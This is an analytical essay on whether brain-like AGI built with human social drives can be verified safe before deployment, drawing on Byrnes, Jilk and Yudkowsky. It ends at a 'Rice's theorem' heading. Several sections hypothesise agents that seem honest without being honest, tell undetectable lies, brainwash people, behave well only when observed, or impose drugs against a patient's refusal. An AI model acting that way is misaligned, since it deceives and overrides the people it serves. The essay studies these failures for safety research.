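# Predicting the behaviour of AI agents with human-like social motives: what can and cannot be verified before deployment

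## Agents with human-like social drives, and what a guarantee would require

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do the full range of mental work people do, from proving theorems to running a company. Safety researchers would like such a system to care what happens to people, and one proposal is to model its drives on those humans are born with. People sometimes help strangers, keep promises when nobody is watching and feel ashamed of lying, and these habits seem to come at least partly from innate drives. If programmers could work out what those drives are and build something similar into a machine, it might come to care about people in roughly the way people do.

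Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has worked on this idea for years. He studies brain-like AGI, meaning AGI that learns and chooses by principles similar to the human brain's. Nobody has built one, so for now people can reason about the design but cannot test it. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent version will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he says it might take more or less time.

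### Where the drives go

Reinforcement learning is training in which an agent learns to do what earns a numerical reward. Programmers write a reward function, code that assigns a number to what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to raise those numbers. In a chess program, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. This reward function contains no chess strategy, so whatever the program learns about weak pawns and open files, it learns because that knowledge helps it win.

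Good motives do not develop in an agent trained without a reward. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. If its reward function always returned zero, it would make random moves forever and would certainly not begin to pursue justice. He uses the example to argue against people who expect intelligence alone to produce good motives.

Byrnes thinks the human brain runs a form of reinforcement learning that engineers have yet to invent. On his account, the cortex starts out knowing almost nothing and learns from experience, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. In this vocabulary, an innate drive is one term in the reward function, a term that genes fix in animals and programmers would fix in machines. A learned social motivation is a lasting desire concerning other people (to help them,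 to be honest with them, to have them like you) that training and experience produce from the innate drives. Predicting behaviour is difficult mostly because programmers would write only the drives and not the motivations that develop from them.

The neuroscience is disputed. Byrnes lists the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would reject his picture, because they think the cortex comes with specialised machinery already in it. In support of his view, he points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting, sociability and aggression, and he expects human brains to have counterparts. That is decent evidence that the hypothalamus matters for social behaviour, but weaker evidence that the cortex contributes no social machinery of its own. If the evolutionary psychologists are right, an agent with copied hypothalamic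 circuits and a blank artificial cortex would lack part of what makes people sociable, and its designers might not know which part. The idea that evolution built specific training signals has other supporters. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk, describes its writer's 2016 proposal that the brain probably has many such signals, each suited to teaching some part of the cortex what an animal needs, and calls them a badly neglected subject.

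Designers need not copy every human drive. In *Two subsystems*, an earlier part of his series, Byrnes sorts the possible drives into three groups: those that general intelligence may need anyway, such as curiosity; other human drives, such as one towards kindness to friends; and anything else a programmer adds. The proposal draws mainly on two human drives, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. The first comes from believing that someone you care about feels good, and the second from believing that such a person thinks well of you. He would leave out spite, rage and the lust for power. He thinks the circuit behind compassion is separate enough from the one behind schadenfreude that designers could strengthen the first and weaken the second, though he expects side effects and calls the situation a bit of a mess.

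He condenses the plan into a formula, which he admits is oversimplified:

*suitable innate social drives + suitable life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals and values*

An agent's values depend largely on how its drives combine with its life history, and nobody has a theory that predicts the resulting values from these two things.

### Two sources of confidence, and two arguments for safety

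Byrnes contrasts this plan with a more familiar one, which he calls "controlled AGI". In that plan, the designers choose a particular goal, such as "design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe" or "do what I ask", and try to give the AGI exactly that goal. If they succeed, their confidence comes from knowing the agent's goal. With what he calls "social-instinct AGI", they would not know the agent's goals in any detail, so their confidence would have to come from knowing the process that produced them, much as you might trust a stranger's child because you know something about how children turn out.

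Byrnes wants researchers to pursue both plans. The methods overlap, since techniques for steering an AGI towards a chosen goal could also help to debug one with social drives, and social drives might act as a buffer if a controlled AGI did something wildly unexpected. No one knows whether either plan is feasible. Byrnes is somewhat more hopeful about social drives, because nature contains working examples of creatures with human social instincts but none of a "controlled" general intelligence.

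How would someone argue, before release, that a social-instinct AGI will do what people want? Byrnes describes two arguments.

Predicting an AGI's behaviour is easy if the AGI lies within the human distribution (the range of bodies, brains, upbringings and circumstances found among actual people) in every respect. Everything observed about people would then apply to it, so we could predict its behaviour without a theory, from how people with similar histories behave.

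For the hard argument, researchers would first have to understand exactly how innate social drives combine with life experience to form moral intuitions. Byrnes says the textbook on this subject does not yet exist. If researchers had that understanding, they could work out which features of the drives and of the experience have which effects, and design an agent accordingly. The agent could then differ from people in many ways, because the theory would account for the differences.

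Byrnes thinks only the hard argument is available, and his reasons are hard to rebut. A future AGI is unlikely to grow up in a human body in a human community. The copy of the circuits will almost certainly be incomplete, and he suggests that we can realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry responsible for 80% of human social intuition and behaviour. Any deliberate improvement, such as removing spite, makes the agent less like a human. Its intelligence may also be of a different order, since engineers could give it ten times as many virtual neurons as fit in a human skull. Byrnes says he does not know whether that would alter its motives. He sees no obvious link between brilliance and goodness in people. The mathematician Emmy Noether was both brilliant and good, but William Shockley, who shared a Nobel prize for the transistor, later campaigned for eugenics. Even if there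 were a reliable link among humans, Byrnes would hesitate to extend it far beyond them.

The agent will resemble people in many respects, and most of what we know about people may carry over to it. But to say which differences are harmless, we need an account of what each feature contributes, and giving that account means making the same hard argument again. A single human case shows how little we can infer without one. Byrnes cites the Irish writer Christopher Nolan, who lived with quadriplegia and became an acclaimed author and poet, as evidence that intelligence does not depend on full use of a body. The case supports that claim, but Nolan also grew up among people who talked to him and cared for him, so we cannot learn from his life what happens to someone's motives when the body and the community are both missing.

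The easy argument also gives less assurance than it seems to. People differ, and some do terrible things, so even if an AGI were just like a human, we would be as uncertain about its behaviour as we are about a stranger's.

### Why a good upbringing is not enough

Even if experience is half of the formula, it can't replace the other half. People new to the subject often make this mistake when they suggest raising the AGI in a loving family. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AGI, calls it the "detached lever fallacy", after a science-fiction plot that somebody described to him. The heroes board an alien ship that can pass through solid rock, pry off the lever that controls this ability and carry it home, after which their own ship can pass through rock too. The lever should have been useless without the machinery it was attached to.

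Yudkowsky argues that parental love works on children because evolution built the machinery that responds to it. He adds that a conditional response is harder to build than an unconditional one. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it must also sense the cold and connect that sense to fur growth. By the same reasoning, "become kind if your parents are kind" is harder to program than plain kindness. Children also do more than copy the people around them. For example, children who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages end up speaking a full language with a grammar that nobody around them used.

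The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether a grown AI's state would still depend on the environment that raised it. Yudkowsky agreed that it would, in whatever way its programmers had arranged.

Against a plan to raise an AI with unspecified insides, this seems to me decisive.

It does not affect the plan that David Jilk and colleagues proposed in 2017, which was to reverse-engineer the basic human social drives, build them into the AGI, and only then give it a caring upbringing. Jilk later went further. In *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, he argues for a machine that resembles the brain throughout, in higher thinking as well as perception, and that people educate and raise much like a child. He doubts that any formula for reward could capture human interests. Byrnes could agree, since his reward function is meant to start the growth of good values and does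 not have to describe them.

In the dialogue *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Yudkowsky responds to the suggestion that evolution made children ready to take reward and punishment as moral lessons, where another kind of mind might merely comply. He thinks that this and several other things would go wrong at once in an AI, and that it would not save anyone if one or even three of them went as they do in children. He and Byrnes disagree about how complete a copy of the human circuitry has to be. Byrnes hopes that a fifth of it might yield most of the behaviour, while Yudkowsky expects a partial copy to fail. Neither has an experiment that would settle the question.

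Byrnes suspects that raising an AGI in a loving family would probably work if it already had the right drives, but he is less sure that this is necessary or practical. If a brain-like AGI ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it could live through about twenty years of experience in a week, and thousands of hours of conversation with human carers would take up nearly all of the training time. A company that skipped those conversations would finish first. He wonders whether the AGI could instead learn mostly by watching videos of people, perhaps with labels to mark who deserves admiration, but he does not know if this would work.

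A brain-like AGI would keep learning after release (continual learning), so the agent in use would differ somewhat from the agent people tested. Byrnes compares the programmers to parents, who often shape a child's behaviour while the child lives at home, then watch the grown child move to a distant city and settle into different habits. As a first approximation, he thinks the early environment hardly matters in the long run, because the agent will drift towards whatever suits its drives and the world it finds. But he adds that an AGI might take irreversible steps early on, or alter its own code in a way that makes its early wishes permanent. The values that programmers observe during training might therefore fade or last, depending on details of a design that does not exist yet.

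### Three questions and a babysitter

Three questions about such an agent are separate: whether anyone can build it, whether it would behave well, and whether anyone could know that beforehand. Byrnes is moderately hopeful about the first. On the second, he claims only that the approach might work. He expects the version he currently prefers to fail, though he thinks the alternatives are worse. Even if the answer to the first two questions were yes, the third would remain open, just as many people turn out to be trustworthy though nobody could have proved it in advance.

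Two parents hiring a babysitter call her references and have her look after their son on three afternoons while they work upstairs. If all goes well, they have grounds for confidence, because the evidence suggests she is very likely to look after him properly. They do not have a guarantee, which is a demonstration that an agent will behave in a stated way in every situation it may meet. For the babysitter, those situations include a fire, a seizure, and a phone call with terrible news about her own family.

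On Saturday the parents go out for the evening. The sitter is alone in the house, it is dark, and the boy has a fever. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which an agent learned its behaviour or was tested and those it meets later. The three afternoons are still some evidence of how she will behave on Saturday, but how much depends on *why* she behaved well. The parents' absence should change little if she is fond of the boy, but it could change a great deal if she was behaving well for the parents upstairs. Continual learning also matters, because after two years of Saturdays she will be more skilled, or more careless, than the person they tried out.

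The parents can rely on Byrnes's easy argument because their sitter is human and they have known people all their lives. Even so, it gives them only confidence, not a guarantee. With an AGI, they would still have the three afternoons, but much less of their lifetime's experience would apply.

### What a proof would have to cover

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, sets out what it would take to guarantee an agent's behaviour. He treats an agent as a system that acts, perceives the result and acts again, so its history is a sequence of actions and perceptions. Under a standard of behaviour, some histories count as good and the rest as bad. Verifying the agent means showing that after any good history, whatever it perceives next, it acts in a way that keeps the history good. This requires a proof that covers every history, because tests sample only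 a few.

Learning makes proof much harder, because the proof must account for how every possible sequence of experiences would change the agent. Jilk adds that developers would need a new proof each time they changed the code. He does not claim that proof is always impossible. For example, an agent that never acts is easy to verify, but it is useless.

Jilk also distinguishes between an agent's intentions, its actions and the outcomes of those actions. People who write about safe AI often treat the three as one. He imagines an agent with an inner component whose only output is a declaration that it will choose the good action. Its builders could easily prove that the component always makes this declaration, and they would then have an agent with provably good intentions. But the proof would be empty, because the rest of the machine determines what the agent does. Real motives do influence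 actions, but even good ones don't guarantee good actions or outcomes. A babysitter who adores a boy may give him a biscuit with peanuts in it because she doesn't know about his allergy. The social-drive proposal is about motives, so even a proof that the AGI truly cares about people would leave open what it does for them and how that turns out. Jilk argues that settling those questions would require a complete model of the world, including the people in it.

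He concludes that writers on general AI should give up words like "guarantee" and "ensure". He accepts that some methods may justify some confidence that one approach is safer than another, but expects that confidence to be limited. His arguments support the first conclusion much better than the second, because they count against certainty about an open world but do little to show how high a probability good evidence might support. Acting without proof can still be reasonable, as it probably was for the parents who went out on Saturday.

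Engineers who test today's AI agents have settled on this more modest kind of target. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of 262 papers, argues that checking an agent's parts and running it on benchmarks is not enough, because the behaviour that matters develops as the agent plans, uses tools, remembers and adapts. The survey's standard is behaviour that stays within acceptable bounds as the surroundings change. Someone must still set those bounds and find evidence that an agent with learned motives will stay within them in situations where nobody has observed it.

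## Predicting behaviour from the design of the drives

Such evidence could come from the design itself, which Byrnes's hard argument relies on. That argument needs a theory of social drives, which Byrnes has been looking for since 2019. He now has a proposal for Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward that covers everything from brain cells to everyday feelings such as pity and pride.

### How an innate circuit could respond to a learned thought

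Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu finds you cute, and you feel a rush of pleasure. Your genes can't have specified a response to this exact event, because they contain no information about Jun or Xiu. On Byrnes's account, your cortex stores what you know about them as unlabelled learned patterns. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how this news sets off a reaction that a remark about the weather does not, when the hypothalamus has no direct access to what a pattern means.

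Programmers can easily write a reward for winning at chess, because the program can check the board. A reward for "someone I care about feels better" is much harder, because they must write it before the agent has learned anything, when nobody can say which pattern inside the agent will come to stand for that idea.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes starts from crude detectors in the brainstem. One detects spiders by their scuttling, and others detect people by their faces, voices and the way they walk. These detectors work without learning, but they make mistakes. For example, a centipede can set off the spider detector. The detectors for people all switch on the same signal, which Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is a member of one's own species.

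A learning system then picks up which patterns of activity in the cortex tend to accompany the brainstem's reaction. With practice, its prediction can trigger the reaction without the detectors, which is why you shiver when somebody tells you there is a spider behind you. *Social drives 1* (2025), a later essay by Byrnes, explains why an animal would need this. An animal that felt fear only while it could see the spider would soon learn to feel better by closing its eyes.

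The system must also attach reactions to the right thoughts. If a spider appears while you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift, you should not end up afraid of Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem forces attention onto the spider and allows learning only while attention stays there. A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* objected that the fear should still spread to the dark corner, the person standing nearby and the fabric of one's shirt. Byrnes answered that attention moves about ten times a second, so the cortex is mostly occupied with the spider when the learning happens. This is plausible, but it means that what an agent learns to fear or love depends on fine details of timing.

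Part of the proposal explains how the brain registers other people's feelings. For example, you look up and see your boss, Zoe, who is tense. The flag comes on, and for a fraction of a second you pay less attention to your own body. During that moment, the part of your cortex that represents feelings settles on whatever fits the rest of your thought, which is about Zoe. A predictor that learned from your own body what tension is like now signals tension. Because the flag is on, the hypothalamus can treat that signal as information about Zoe.

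Two further signals turn this reading into a reward. One marks the other person as friend or enemy, and the other is bodily arousal, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. Roughly:

*reward = (friend or enemy) × (how much is at stake) × (how good the person seems to feel)*

Byrnes thinks that compassion and spite come from a single circuit, because another person's pain is unpleasant to us if we see them as a friend (which counts as positive) and pleasant if we see them as an enemy (which counts as negative).

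Byrnes argues that the circuit behind compassion also produces Approval Reward. The circuit fires most strongly when someone looks you in the eye or says "hey". At those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you, so you learn to want people to feel good about you in particular. When the circuit fires at someone who hasn't noticed you, you learn to want them to feel good in general. Byrnes imagines a woman who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely reacts to a figure in the corner of her eye. He expects her to crave admiration more than she feels compassion. If he is right, the balance between these motives in a machine would depend on its sensors and the situations it was trained in, as well as on the reward its programmers wrote.

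To build human-like social drives into an agent, designers would need to find the agent's concepts of human emotions and label them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes leans towards letting the agent watch a lot of video and then searching inside it for those concepts. Video could supply Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because the people on screen are not thinking about the agent, so the agent would also need conversations with live people. Byrnes says nobody has a complete working model of human emotions, and he isn't sure whether the fragments we have would be enough.

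### How much of this neuroscience supports

Byrnes considers the detectors, the predictors, and the division of the brain into learning and steering parts rock-solid. He is fairly confident about the attention mechanism and the reading of other people's feelings. He calls the specific social circuits speculative, and oversimplified at best. These are his own judgements, and evolutionary psychologists dispute the part he is most sure of.

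Animals plainly have innate reactions to their own kind, since they mate, fight, huddle and look after their young. Some also help each other in flexible ways. Byrnes cites a 2015 experiment by Márquez and colleagues, in which rats helped other rats by choosing one arm of a maze, and a 2014 experiment by Bartal and colleagues, in which rats freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. He concedes that neither result requires the circuit he proposes, because a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

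Nobody has found the circuit. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes says that, to his knowledge, the friend and enemy cells have not yet been identified. He guesses that they resemble the cells for hunger and fullness, two groups in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other. Evidence from people will be hard to get. The hypothalamus is very small and functional brain scans can't readily show it, according to an interview in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Understanding control instinctive behaviour*. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, a review, covers how social rank, memory and isolation affect whether company is pleasant or unpleasant, and discusses how company might turn from welcome to unwelcome as isolation continues. Such work fits the idea that the brain gives social encounters a positive or negative sign, but it doesn't show that one circuit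 produces compassion, spite and the wish for approval.

The theory is also still changing. Byrnes now warns readers of *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier account, that very little in it is still worth reading. He used to think that we want people's approval in proportion to how much we admire them, but now thinks that we want it in proportion to how much seems to be at stake when we deal with them. Among humans, the people we admire most are often also the ones with whom the most seems to be at stake. But an AGI might most admire the carers who talk to it every day, while whoever controls its servers has the most power over its future. It would then most want to please its carers under the old version of the theory, and whoever controls its servers under the new one.

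A reader of *Social drives 1* suggested several experiments on people that might settle such questions. One was to record from the brow and cheek muscles to see whether admiration and blame for the same person alternate or mix. Byrnes doubted that the experiments were worth the time. If people with stage fright looked at the audience's eyes more than others did, he could say that eye contact causes the fear, and if they looked less, he could say that frightened people avoid eye contact. He acknowledges the danger of making up explanations after the fact, but thinks he is fairly good at avoiding it. Still, a programmer can't yet use a theory that fits either result in people to predict which result to expect from a machine.

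### From a moment's reward to a lasting motive

Byrnes defines a desire as a learned idea that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. If you often feel better when a friend cheers up, your friend's happiness becomes something you want. Such a desire can last for decades, but the learning never stops, so the desire fades if it no longer predicts reward. You might return to a hobby after one miserable and embarrassing afternoon, but you would give it up if every afternoon went that way. An AGI that kept learning after release would stay kind only while kindness, or the thought of it, continued to bring reward.

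Sympathy Reward produces compassion, and Byrnes thinks it also underlies much moral reasoning, because it is part of why a principle such as "prevent suffering" feels right. A powerful agent with Sympathy Reward as its only social drive would be dangerous, because it would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible whether or not they agreed. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that straps everyone to tables on heroin drips. He relies on Approval Reward to prevent this.

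Byrnes derives the wish for credit, the pursuit of status and the habit of following norms from Approval Reward. Pride takes longer to develop. Because the predictors respond to thoughts, you can get a little reward by imagining how you look to someone you admire, and Byrnes suspects that many people do this about 10,000 times a day. If your friends like baggy jeans, you feel a flicker of pride when you put on a pair in an empty house. In time this habit shapes which desires you regard as your own. For example, if a woman enjoys both solitary walks and reading in bed, and her friends admire walkers, she will think of walking as what she really wants and reading as an addiction. She would think the reverse if her friends were bookish.

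Other researchers describe pride in similar terms. Andrea Estrada reported for the University of California, Santa Barbara, on a 2018 study whose lead author, Daniel Sznycer, calls pride an internal reward that draws us towards acts other people value. His co-author Leda Cosmides would reject Byrnes's picture of the cortex, so people can agree about what pride does even if they disagree about how the brain is organised. This agreement is encouraging for the everyday part of Byrnes's theory, but it is not evidence for or against the brain circuit he proposes.

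Whether Approval Reward is enough to make an agent follow norms is more contested. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival view, in which people have psychological mechanisms dedicated to picking up the rules around them, obeying them and punishing people who break them. If that is correct, an agent with Approval Reward but without those mechanisms might want to be liked but be poor at absorbing norms.

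A reader of *Social drives 2* found a related gap. Approval might explain why people keep punishing rule-breakers once everyone expects it, but it doesn't explain how the punishing started. Byrnes replied with an example. Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, but their parents will buy only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone learns from such conflicts that anger shows what a person cares about, and later people display anger to impress those who share their values. The explanation is ingenious, but it starts with the hostile side of the circuit, which Byrnes would like to leave out of an AGI.

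He suggests that the omission may be harmless, because an agent without spite could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But he also points out that an agent meant to read other people's feelings through its own may fail to recognise spite if it has never felt it. Designers might therefore have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training. One commenter on *Notes on technical alignment* suspects that the friendly and hostile drives come from the same processes, and that separating them will get harder as the system becomes more capable. Nobody has evidence for or against this.

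### Who counts as someone to care about

Byrnes spends much of his 2026 notes on three ways an agent with both rewards could go wrong. He presents two of them as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The other concerns the agent's moral circle, the set of beings whose feelings matter to it. The agent may treat people as most of us treat bacteria if the circle is too small, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if it is too large.

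People's circles of concern vary because the innate detectors are reliable only in easy cases, responding to family members and ignoring bacteria. Bees fall in between, and a person may think of them as little machines until a blog post or an admired friend changes her mind. Motives also affect whom people care about, because another person's suffering is unpleasant to a sympathetic observer, who can end the unpleasantness by helping or by looking away. *Social drives 1* lists five ways to turn sympathy down or off: stop paying attention, stop seeing the sufferer as a person, see them as an enemy, see them as unimportant, or believe that they are really fine. Byrnes thinks people use all five.

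He replies that programmers could use ordinary machine learning to tune the detectors to people specifically, and could prevent the friend-or-enemy signal from ever turning negative. The second measure would block only one of the five routes. An agent that never saw anyone as an enemy could still learn that its day goes better when it doesn't think about a certain group of people, or could persuade itself that they are doing well.

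According to Byrnes, the wish to seem compassionate and anxiety that pulls attention back to the sufferer stop people from always looking away, perhaps along with love and a general drive to think about other people. He says in a footnote that he sees basically no use for those last two drives in AGI, but elsewhere in the same document he recommends making attention to people rewarding in itself. The recommendation seems the better judgement, since on his own account an agent with nothing drawing its attention to people would have every incentive to look away.

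A commenter pointed out that an agent might care about everybody, but so much less about distant people that it would sacrifice them for a small gain to people close to it. The commenter's example is an AGI devoted to one country's national security. Testers could easily miss this problem if they only asked the agent about people close to it.

### Good conduct when nobody can find out

Byrnes considers himself unusually scrupulous about honesty. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. His pessimist argues that this picture comes to mind because discovery is at least faintly possible, whereas a superintelligence could devise lies that no one could discover. On this view, Approval Reward makes people of roughly equal power cooperate because they can catch and shame each other, but it would not work on an agent far more powerful than everyone else, which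 could even brainwash people into admiring it if it wanted admiration.

The optimist replies that the wish for approval can become independent of any real audience. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and a cartoon character cannot be brainwashed. The optimist also asks Byrnes to examine his own honesty more closely. Byrnes dreads telling a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but he will happily disagree in public and annoy people if he is sure he is right. Fear of disapproval alone would produce the opposite pattern. Byrnes seems to be protecting an image of himself as honest and correct.

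The pessimist then makes a more defensible claim, that pride may work for a while without witnesses but perhaps needs to be renewed by real encounters, because people do start to think and behave badly when they are isolated or hold unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held a great deal of power for thirty years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble, though one example can't settle the matter. Byrnes concludes that some motives do survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they arise only in certain setups.

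Byrnes would rather start by giving the agent an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding than a desire for people's approval. The agent would come to admire others who share that delight, and Approval Reward would then make it proud of having that trait itself. He thinks this is roughly how he became the way he is. Suppose the agent instead started out wanting the approval of a man named Hugh. All the behaviour that earned a reward would have Hugh's approval, but only some of it would be honest. The agent would probably learn to *seem* honest before it learned to *be* honest, since Hugh reacts to how it seems.

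He doesn't fully understand the mechanism. It may rest partly on the assumption that other people enjoy the same things you do, which an intelligent agent would soon notice is false. He now leans towards a kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which could persist as the agent learns more. The difference matters because the agent's honesty would wear off as it got smarter under the first explanation, but might not under the second. His pessimistic view is that the arrangement is terrifyingly convoluted, though he also hopes that a simpler principle lies behind it.

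Critics who consider status central to human motivation would doubt the starting point. Byrnes names Kevin Simler, Robin Hanson, Wei Dai and Aella as writers who think that people mostly act to raise their future prestige, and that they hide this from themselves because self-deception helps. *Pride* (Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm, 2023) supports a link between pride and status, describing pride as the emotional foundation of attaining social rank. A reader commenting on the notes asks how a truth-seeking person chooses which truths to seek, and suggests that the choice probably depends on an unconscious calculation about status. If so, Byrnes has misread the human example he wants to copy, and an AGI without the status motive might have no way to choose which truths to seek.

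Byrnes answers that genes could not build in a goal as abstract as status. In his model, the wish for credit, the wish for status and the habit of following norms all come from Approval Reward in the same way, and none is secretly a means to another. He points to people who stand by a principle even though they expect everyone to scorn them. He would guide the agent's choice of topics by giving it some long-term goals, such as wanting the future to go well, alongside its pleasure in working things out.

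*Social drives 2* calls its disagreement with the prestige theory minor because both accounts predict more or less the same human behaviour. That similarity makes AGI harder to predict, because ordinary human life offers few situations that distinguish the underlying motives. A person who wants admiration and a person who takes pride in honesty may behave alike for a lifetime, because neither can rewire anyone's brain. In an agent that could, the two motives would lead to very different acts.

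### When concern for outcomes overpowers concern for conduct

An agent with both rewards would care about how people end up feeling and also about behaving well. Byrnes's pessimist expects the concern for outcomes to eventually prevail. Suppose the agent would like a world full of blissful beings but also respects social norms. It could nudge the norms a little each year without breaking any, perhaps without noticing, until people accepted the blissful world.

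The optimist objects that this treats good character as short-sighted. An agent that took pride in its conduct could notice that it was steadily shifting human culture and disapprove of that too. Human culture drifts because no one is in charge of it, whereas a single superintelligence could plan ahead. The pessimist replies that this is inconsistent, because the optimist called concern for conduct safe on the grounds that it ignores distant outcomes, and now expects an agent with that concern to monitor them. The optimist answers that a person can care about her whole life story, which includes both being decent today and helping to bring about a good future. That describes some people well enough, but it doesn't tell us which of the two takes priority when they conflict.

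He then argues that Sympathy Reward should have a range of strengths where it does something important without overriding everything else, since an enormously strong version would make the agent force bliss on everyone and a vanishingly weak one would do nothing. The pessimist grants this with an "I guess", but notes that the argument isn't airtight and that nobody knows the right setting.

An invented example shows where the argument could fail. An agent scores each act as *w* times the pleasure it causes plus the approval it earns, where *w* is the strength of the agent's sympathy. It chooses the act with the higher score. A patient refuses a drug that would make him happier. Imposing the drug scores 10 for pleasure and −6 for approval, while respecting his refusal scores 2 for pleasure and 1 for approval.

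*Impose: 10w − 6*

*Respect: 2w + 1*

The agent imposes the drug only if 10*w* − 6 is greater than 2*w* + 1, which requires *w* to be above 0.875. Testers try an agent whose *w* is 0.5. It respects the refusal and passes, because respecting the refusal scores 2 and imposing the drug scores −1.

Later, chemists invent a drug that gives 100 units of pleasure. Imposing it scores 100*w* − 6, and the threshold falls to 7/98, or about 0.07. The agent that passed the test now imposes the drug, by 44 points to 2, although nothing inside it has changed. Any drug worth more than 16 units would have led it to do the same.

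Designers might respond by choosing a smaller *w*, but then sympathy may be too weak to make the agent help. In another invented case, the agent can help someone whom everyone despises. Helping causes 4 units of pleasure and loses the agent 1 unit of approval, while walking past scores zero on both. The agent helps only if *w* exceeds 0.25. Before the new drug, any value between 0.25 and 0.875 gives good behaviour in both cases. Afterwards, *w* would have to be both above 0.25 and below 0.07, which is impossible. The optimist can be right about both extremes and still find no usable value between them, because a strength of sympathy that is too weak for one situation can be too strong for another.

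The example is unfair to Byrnes in one respect, because it raises the pleasure tenfold but leaves the disapproval unchanged. If people objected ten times as strongly to the stronger drug, imposing it would score −60 for approval, the threshold would be about 0.62, and the agent would still respect the refusal. Designers could also cap the reward for pleasure. So a workable setting might exist, but to find it, designers would need to know how each reward grows in conditions that don't exist yet, and the original test shows only that *w* is no higher than 0.875. Byrnes's agent would also act on desires learned from the two rewards rather than on their literal sum, and nobody knows how the strength of a reward affects the strength of the resulting desire.

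The optimist adds that people feel sympathy too, yet do not generally force happiness on each other. *Social drives 1* agrees that in humans Approval Reward usually outweighs the pull towards making people feel better, though it mentions lobotomies as a historical case where that pull led to something awful. The pessimist accepts the point for the short term but suspects that, over a long enough time, humanity too is heading for bliss. Human restraint so far is real evidence, but people have had only weak drugs, and their neighbours have been strong enough to resist.

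### Whether to keep correcting the agent, and whether to fix its values

Even a well-balanced agent would have to stay balanced as the world changed, and Byrnes describes two dilemmas this raises. One concerns the agent's gut reactions. People could label examples of honest and dishonest conduct, and the agent could learn from the labels to feel good about one and bad about the other. If it keeps learning from new labels, it will eventually reach questions where the labels are wrong. For example, once it can write arguments that no human can check, people will label as honest whatever convinces them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. But if the agent stops learning from labels, its reactions stay fixed while its understanding continues to develop. Its old aversion to lying may not help it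 judge whether editing the memories of a copy of itself is dishonest.

The other dilemma is whether to lock in certain values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If designers don't, they cannot reason about what the agent will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. Locking values in rules out moral growth, and the design may break when the concepts behind those values change.

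Byrnes says he kept rejecting one plan because of one side of a dilemma, then rejecting its replacement because of the other side. He now regards both dilemmas as facts of life that humanity would face even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he mostly favours continued updating and unlocked values, because human societies already work that way.

Leaving an agent's values unlocked is sensible for someone who wants the agent to do well, but it makes the agent harder to predict. Byrnes himself describes it as giving up the ability to reason about what the agent will want after radical change. A finished theory of the drives might therefore help predict an agent's early behaviour but be much less useful for predicting its behaviour a century later, or after an intellectual revolution.

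He suggests two ways to reduce the problem. His preferred AGI would be a blunt truth-seeker that studies the dangers of superintelligence and advises people but leaves the action to them, so it could think about some of the hardest changes before they happened. He admits that this has limits, because an agent can overturn its own worldview through philosophical reflection alone. He would also trust the agent to use foresight to protect its values. That helps if those values are good, but an agent could protect bad values just as carefully.

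A commenter proposes that the agent predict where a change to itself would eventually lead and judge the change by the result, so that it might refuse one that ended in torture. To keep the agent from defending an arbitrary quirk in the same way, the commenter would add a motive to defer to human feedback, real or modelled. This would make the agent's development less haphazard, but the people checking the agent would also have to verify its forecasts about itself and its willingness to defer.

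### Tests that nobody has written

A mature version of the hard argument would list its assumptions separately, each with a test protocol to reduce the risk that it is wrong. One assumption might be that the agent still takes pride in honesty after it learns that no one can check its claims. Another might be that its sympathy extends to people it has never met. Byrnes wants a list like this, but he says at the end of *Notes on technical alignment* that his work is very far short of it. There would be little time to devise the tests in the emergency he writes for, in which someone has already built a powerful and ruthless brain-like AGI and other groups are at most a year or two behind, quite possibly only months.

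Byrnes's next project is to study human personality. Adults differ in how compassionate, honest or status-seeking they are, and he believes that much of the difference comes from genes that set the strength of each innate drive. If he could trace how those settings lead to adult character, he would have something close to the map from reward function to motives that a programmer needs. A commenter warns that he may find very little, because research connecting personality to genes and brain circuits is thin and scattered. The map would also describe only people, so he would still have to show which parts of it hold for a machine.

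## Mathematical limits on verifying a trained agent

Designers who lack a complete theory of the drives could try to check the finished agent instead, either by analysing its program to prove that it will behave well or by inferring its motives from its behaviour. Both methods have mathematical limits. A proof may be unobtainable because no program can answer every question about other programs. Different motives can also produce the same behaviour, so no method of studying behaviour can always identify the motive behind it.

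### Rice's theorem

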